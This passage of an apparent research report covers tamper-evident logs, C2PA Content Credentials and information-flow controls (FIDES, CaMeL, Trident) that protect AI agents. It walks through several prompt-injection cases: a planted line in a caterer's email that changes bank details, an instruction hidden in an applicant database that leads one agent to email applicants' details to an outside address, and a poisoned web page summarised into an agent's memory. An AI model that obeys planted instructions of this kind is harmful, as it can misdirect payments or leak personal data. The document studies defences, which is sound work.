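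Most of the research prototypes from 2026 record what agents do, not how the data changes. *Mandato* (2026), for example, keeps a chained record of every decision and the signed authorisation that applied to it. A company would need both kinds of log to trace a bad order back to an altered row.

Append-only logs also conflict with the need to delete data, such as when a customer asks a company to erase personal information. The agencies acknowledge that organisations may have to remove old material. One solution is to put only hashes in the log and store the encrypted content elsewhere. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable but leaves the hashes in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system this way, but they don't claim that it satisfies European privacy law.

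### False entries with valid signatures

A clerk who enters 400 valves instead of 40, whether by mistake or for a bribe, creates a properly signed entry. The software adds it to the tree, and every later proof succeeds. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge this limit. Their system shows that nobody has changed an entry since it arrived, but someone with permission to add entries can still add bad data.

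*MemLineage* includes a test of signatures and inclusion proofs alone. In scripted attacks on an agent's memory, they stopped every false entry from a writer without a registered key, but none that arrived through a legitimate route, such as a message from another agent or a summary that the agent itself wrote and signed. The researchers also tested a live agent set up to be unusually trusting of its tools, and signatures stopped none of six attacks on banking tasks. The scripted results follow almost directly from the design, but they show that an attacker does not need to steal the agent's key if the agent will sign a summary of a poisoned web page.

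Afterwards, the log still shows whose key signed the entry and when, so the company can review everything else that person changed and restore the earlier values. Employees who know this may be less willing to take the bribe. The company could also require two people to sign changes to its most sensitive records, which would stop a single dishonest clerk but not two who cooperate.

### Logs that nobody checks

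Tampering with a log leaves evidence, but someone has to check for it. Vanhove (2026), in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, writes that many customers turn on Microsoft's ledger feature and never run the verification. Without that step, the feature does not detect an edited database file. Vanhove works for Microsoft, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many customers skip it.

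Even experts can miss entries in a public log. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for one of the company's best-known addresses without permission. Fina said they were for internal testing, and it entered them in the public logs between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders.

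Cloudflare runs some of these logs and sells a service that monitors them for other companies. Its own alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they produced too much noise. Two people reported the problem, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most programs that use this address don't require certificates to be logged.

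A company's inventory may change thousands of times a day, and almost all of those changes are legitimate. If each one triggers an alert, staff will soon ignore the alerts. It seems better to alert someone who would recognise a wrong entry, such as the supplier whenever its bank details change.

Auditors can reduce their work by checking a random sample of roots, and Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. If auditors check 5% of roots, an operator who issues 100 false ones has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection (0.95¹⁰⁰). But a thief may need only one false root for one large payment, and would then escape detection 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore a poor substitute for checking the data before each payment.

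### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a private key can sign false entries as its owner, and those entries will pass every test. *MemLineage* excludes this case from its guarantees. The agent's key is especially exposed if it is stored on the same machine as the agent, so keys are safer in separate hardware or with a separate service, though this doesn't help if the service signs whatever the agent sends it.

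Older entries can remain protected after a theft. If the company sent a signed root to outside storage at noon and the theft happened at one o'clock, any change to the morning's entries will conflict with the noon root, but entries made since noon have no such protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the length of this unprotected period for an agent that records one event per second. It is about 17 minutes if a root is sent out after every 1,000 events, and ten seconds if one is sent after every ten.

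Once the company discovers the theft, it has to cancel the key and tell every program that relies on it. Not all of the prototypes can do this. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a log of decisions about what an AI system may do. It describes the log as local evidence only, because the log has no way to cancel keys and no outside witnesses. After cancelling the key, the company also has to decide when the theft happened, since it can't otherwise tell the owner's last genuine entries from the thief's first ones.

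### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, giving the auditor one that contains 40 valves and the agent one that contains 400. Each log has its own signed root, and every proof is valid within its own log. In the tests of *Agent Flight Recorder*, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of ten such forks, but comparing the roots with copies published elsewhere exposed all ten.

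Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a Certificate Transparency log can also show different versions to different readers, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the methods for fixing this to others.

The basic remedy is for readers to compare the roots they receive. Two different signed roots for a log of the same length prove fraud, because the operator signed both. Crosby and Wallach suggest that users pass roots on to several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, or that the operator publish each root somewhere everyone will see the same one, such as a newspaper.

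*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that audit logs a company runs entirely on its own systems may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the company. Microsoft's digests have the same weakness, because someone who can alter both the database and the stored digests can make them match again.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public record maintained by many computers so that no single operator can rewrite it. For 100,000 events, with one root per 100 events, they estimated a cost of $2.30 on a low-cost network connected to the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider storage that nobody can overwrite enough for an internal audit, and business partners who agree on an independent timestamping service can use that instead. A blockchain is worth considering mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed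 on anyone to trust.

A company with one warehouse and one payment agent might need only a much simpler system. It could email each night's root to its outside accountants, and the agent's software could send them the roots it had used that day. If the operator had shown the agent a different log, the two sets of roots would be inconsistent. The accountants would find out that night, possibly several hours after the agent had sent the money.

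## Checks on where data came from

A company can log changes to its own records, but its agents also read files that other people made. If a customer requests a refund and sends a photo of a cracked pump, the company has no log of what happened to the photo before it arrived. The photo may carry its own signed history. If it doesn't, the agent's software can at least track the photo as coming from the customer and limit what the agent does based on it.

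### Signed histories for media files

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a media file that describe how people and programs made and changed it. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers images, video, audio, PDFs and common Office files.

When a camera that supports C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, takes a photo, it writes a set of statements about the photo, called assertions, such as the date and the camera model. It lists these in a claim and signs the claim. The specification calls the whole package a manifest. The manifest also contains a hash of the picture, which ties it to that picture alone.

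If the customer crops the photo in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest that describes the edit and refers to the first. The program may remove an earlier assertion, such as the photographer's location, but it must record the removal. C2PA advises adding manifests as rarely as possible, for example only when someone exports the finished picture, because signing takes time and may require an online service.

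To check the photo, the company's software would go through these steps:

1. It finds the newest manifest and the claim inside it.
2. It checks the signature on the claim.
3. It checks the timestamp, and whether anyone has revoked the signer's certificate.
4. It checks that the assertions match the claim.
5. It checks the manifests of earlier versions of the photo.
6. It computes the hash of the photo itself and compares it with the one in the manifest.

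C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the possible results of checking a photo's credentials. "Valid" means the record is intact and nobody has tampered with the photo. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. The software may also find no credentials.

Even a trusted result doesn't show that the pump is cracked. The metadata contains claims, and the signature shows who made them. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the NSA wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, cautions that the metadata alone doesn't let anyone "determine whether a piece of content is 'true'". In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, likewise write that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

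### When a platform strips the record

A screenshot doesn't contain the original file's credentials, and many websites remove credentials from uploaded files. Washington Post reporters tested eight social platforms by posting a credentialed video made with OpenAI's Sora, according to a passage quoted in the AI Incident Database. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them.

Adoption is growing from a low base. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had approved 54, from 31 companies, by May 2026. In March 2026, the publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the platforms together labelled about a third of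 516 posts. Both audits measured whether platforms labelled AI content, and a platform can add a label even if it then discards the signed record.

Some failures began with the AI companies. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found no sign that Meta's AI image generator attached Content Credentials. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the generator marks its images in another format, which Instagram sometimes read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

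From 1 January 2027, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will forbid platforms with more than two million monthly users from knowingly removing signatures or certain provenance data, as far as this is technically feasible. An amendment that became law in September 2026 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026) extends the ban to files that users download. It doesn't require platforms to keep personal information, so a photographer's name may still disappear.

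A picture's lost record is sometimes recoverable. The software that creates the file can hide a watermark in the picture that survives a screenshot and points to a stored copy of the record. It can also store a fingerprint, a number computed from the picture's appearance, to help match a stripped copy to its record. But attackers can remove or fake some watermarks, and a fingerprint match is only probably correct.

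Official advice on missing records is inconsistent. C2PA tells readers to treat such files cautiously, while the NSA says a missing record shouldn't automatically make a file less trustworthy, because people leave out information for privacy and other legitimate reasons. The NSA's position seems more practical for the refund agent, since rejecting every photo without a record would turn away many honest customers. But the agent shouldn't treat a missing record as evidence that a photo is genuine either, because a dishonest customer can remove a record that identifies the picture as AI-generated. The company could approve small refunds faster when photos have good credentials and send the other photos through its usual checks.

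### Faults in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the standard doesn't reliably provide even the limited protection it is meant to provide. They could replace a photo's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. A customer might use this to make last year's photo of a broken pump look recent.

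The standard also doesn't require software to check for revoked certificates. After a photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

A signature may not cover every part of a file. Researchers changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning. A file that nobody has changed can also start to fail the check. A signed image from Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although C2PA says software can check signatures indefinitely if they have trusted timestamps.

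C2PA presents its certification as an independent sign that a product works correctly, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on what companies report about their own products. They consider the standard promising but advise against relying on it yet for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. Most of the faults they identify look fixable. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

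### Labelling data inside an agent

Agents mostly read text, which Content Credentials cover poorly because the signed record needs a file format with room for it, such as a PDF. A database row has no room for it. Some systems therefore have the agent's own software label each piece of data as it arrives.

This method, called information-flow control, is much older than AI agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on it from 1976. In the simplest version, every value is either trusted or untrusted, and combining the two gives an untrusted result, as *Kairos* (2026) explains. If the software multiplies a trusted tax rate by an invoice amount from an untrusted email, the tax due is untrusted.

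*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. A small program around each tool labels the tool's results, often field by field. An email's sender might be labeled trusted because the mail server verified it, while its text is labeled untrusted.

It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's input shaped its output. FIDES therefore marks a model's output as untrusted if any of the input was untrusted. With an ordinary agent, reading one untrusted email would make every later action untrusted, including a payment to the right account.

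FIDES hides untrusted values from the model that chooses the actions. That model receives only a name for each hidden value, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If a decision requires information about the contents, the model can query a second model, which reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, so it can't contain an instruction.

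Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the operator's rules. For example, a rule may require a message to have a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in its body.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first model writes a short program based only on the user's request, and the second extracts information from untrusted sources. Separate software runs the program, labels every value and enforces the rules. An email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new step. CaMeL therefore can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", where the steps have to come from the email.

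### A payment to a caterer

*Trident* (2026) presents a later system that can handle many such requests. In its main example, an employee's manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice. The employee asks the agent to do what the email requests and pay from the team's account. An attacker has added a line to the email saying the caterer's bank details have changed.

1. Before the agent opens the email, a model that sees only the employee's request, the company's rules and the list of tools sets limits for the task. They allow one payment of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's vendor records.
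2. The email arrives. The software stores its text as untrusted and gives the planning model only a name for it.
3. The planning model asks whether the email contains an invoice, and which of the three vendors on file sent it. A second model reads the email and answers "yes" and "Panera". It also extracts the amount, which stays hidden.
4. The planning model looks up Panera in the vendor records. The account number there is trusted, so the software adds it to the payment rule.
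5. The planning model proposes a payment to that account for the hidden amount. The software confirms that the account is trusted and the amount is below the limit, then pays.

If the planning model proposes the account number from the email instead, the software rejects the number because it is untrusted, even if the software doesn't recognise the attacker's line as suspicious.

The amount is less protected. It comes only from the email, so the software can check it only against the $5,000 limit. Someone who changed a $900 bill to $4,900 would get past that check, although the money would still go to Panera. The email could also lead the agent to pay one of the other two vendors.

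The system counts bits to limit how much the email can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Reports of whether an action succeeded can also use a bit each. If the administrator allows b bits in total, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ sequences of actions, so five bits allow at most 32. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer, but in the main tests they set the allowance so high that it never took effect.

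### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded once the software enforced the rules, whether or not the agent used FIDES. Hiding the data without enforcing the rules still let 21 attacks through.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

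| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES completed half the tasks on average, compared with 84% for the agent without rules. Many of the banking tasks it failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because the model mishandled hidden values. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer of these mistakes and raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

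*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with CaMeL and newer models, using teams in which one agent assigns work to others. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked on Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time. Operators with recent models may still need labels, because these attacks are fixed and well known. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite larger tests in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model.

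*Trident*'s developers tested it on 45 harder tasks they wrote, which require reading untrusted data. It completed 54 to 74% of them under attack, depending on the model, which was better on average than CaMeL, FIDES and the other defences they tried. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that the rules didn't already cover.

### Where labels get lost

Source labels protect an agent only if the software carries them through every step. A summary of an agent's memories can easily keep information but drop the record of its source. The same can happen when one agent gives work to another.

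Peters-Gill and colleagues had a team of CaMeL agents send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database had no effect on the agent that read the database or on the agent in charge. But the agent in charge included the summary in its request to a third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data. No attack succeeded after that, but the completion rate on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

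Labels can also miss data that affects a value by keeping a line of code from running. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the value never runs, so "no" keeps its trusted label even though it depends on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL.

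### A known source can still be wrong

A correct label shows where a value came from, but not whether the value is right. If a bribed clerk puts a thief's account number in the vendor records, *Trident* will treat the number as trusted and pay the thief. The system depends on the administrator to choose sound sources and has no way to check that choice.

Even an accurate record can give an outsider some influence. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to change the user's password if it sees a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated the amounts and dates as trusted, and the agent changed the password because one amount was high. The bank may have recorded that amount correctly, but whoever made the payment chose it.

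Untrusted data can also do harm without triggering a rule. Costa et al. describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. If one email contained an instruction to write an empty summary, the agent could send that summary, because the FIDES rules allow untrusted text in a message. A false sales figure would get through too. The operator could require every part of the message to be trusted, but then the agent could hardly summarise email.

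FIDES's result of zero successful attacks partly depends on this choice. With the rules on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks. The researchers excluded cases where the software had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. These exclusions are reasonable when testing whether an attacker can take control of an agent, but changing some text is enough for an attacker who wants to plant a false figure.

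As with planted memories, advice is harder to protect than payments, because FIDES normally checks the agent's tool calls but lets its answers to the user through. The software could label a claim in an answer as coming from an unverified website, but this would help only if the user read the warning and checked the claim.

### Choosing whom to trust

Someone has to decide which sources count as trusted before the agent starts work. The FIDES tests made that decision easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

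A cautious company can start by trusting very little data. *ROPE* (2026) labels data by its verified sender and treats anything it can't fully trace as untrusted, even a file the user named. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for agent memory, distinguishes typed text from pasted text and treats pasted text as untrusted until the user confirms it. This is safer, but it interrupts users more often, and people who have to approve many requests may stop reading them.

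Strict rules could also favour large publishers. A big news organisation can afford approved cameras and software, and is likely to be on any list of trusted sources. A local paper or a single witness may have neither advantage. If agents used only signed material from listed publishers, small publishers would lose readers even when their reporting was better.

Some people have good reasons not to sign their files. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker's distributors require her to use software that supports Content Credentials and asks for her name, email address and country during setup. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously, but the credentials could reveal who she is.

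C2PA responds that its system is open. Its specification is free, and creators decide what information to include. C2PA (2025) says that any organisation that issues certificates and meets its published requirements can join its trust list. Checks under the standard cover only whether provenance data is intact and belongs to the file, not whether the data is "good" or "bad".

This addresses the worry about who can sign, but an operator still needs its own list of publishers for its agents to trust. A small newspaper with valid credentials may not be on that list.

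An agent can use source labels to limit which actions an unlisted source can trigger, rather than blocking the source entirely. If an unlisted local paper reports a fire at a supplier's factory, the agent could ask the supplier whether deliveries will be late, but it would need confirmation from a trusted source before cancelling the order.
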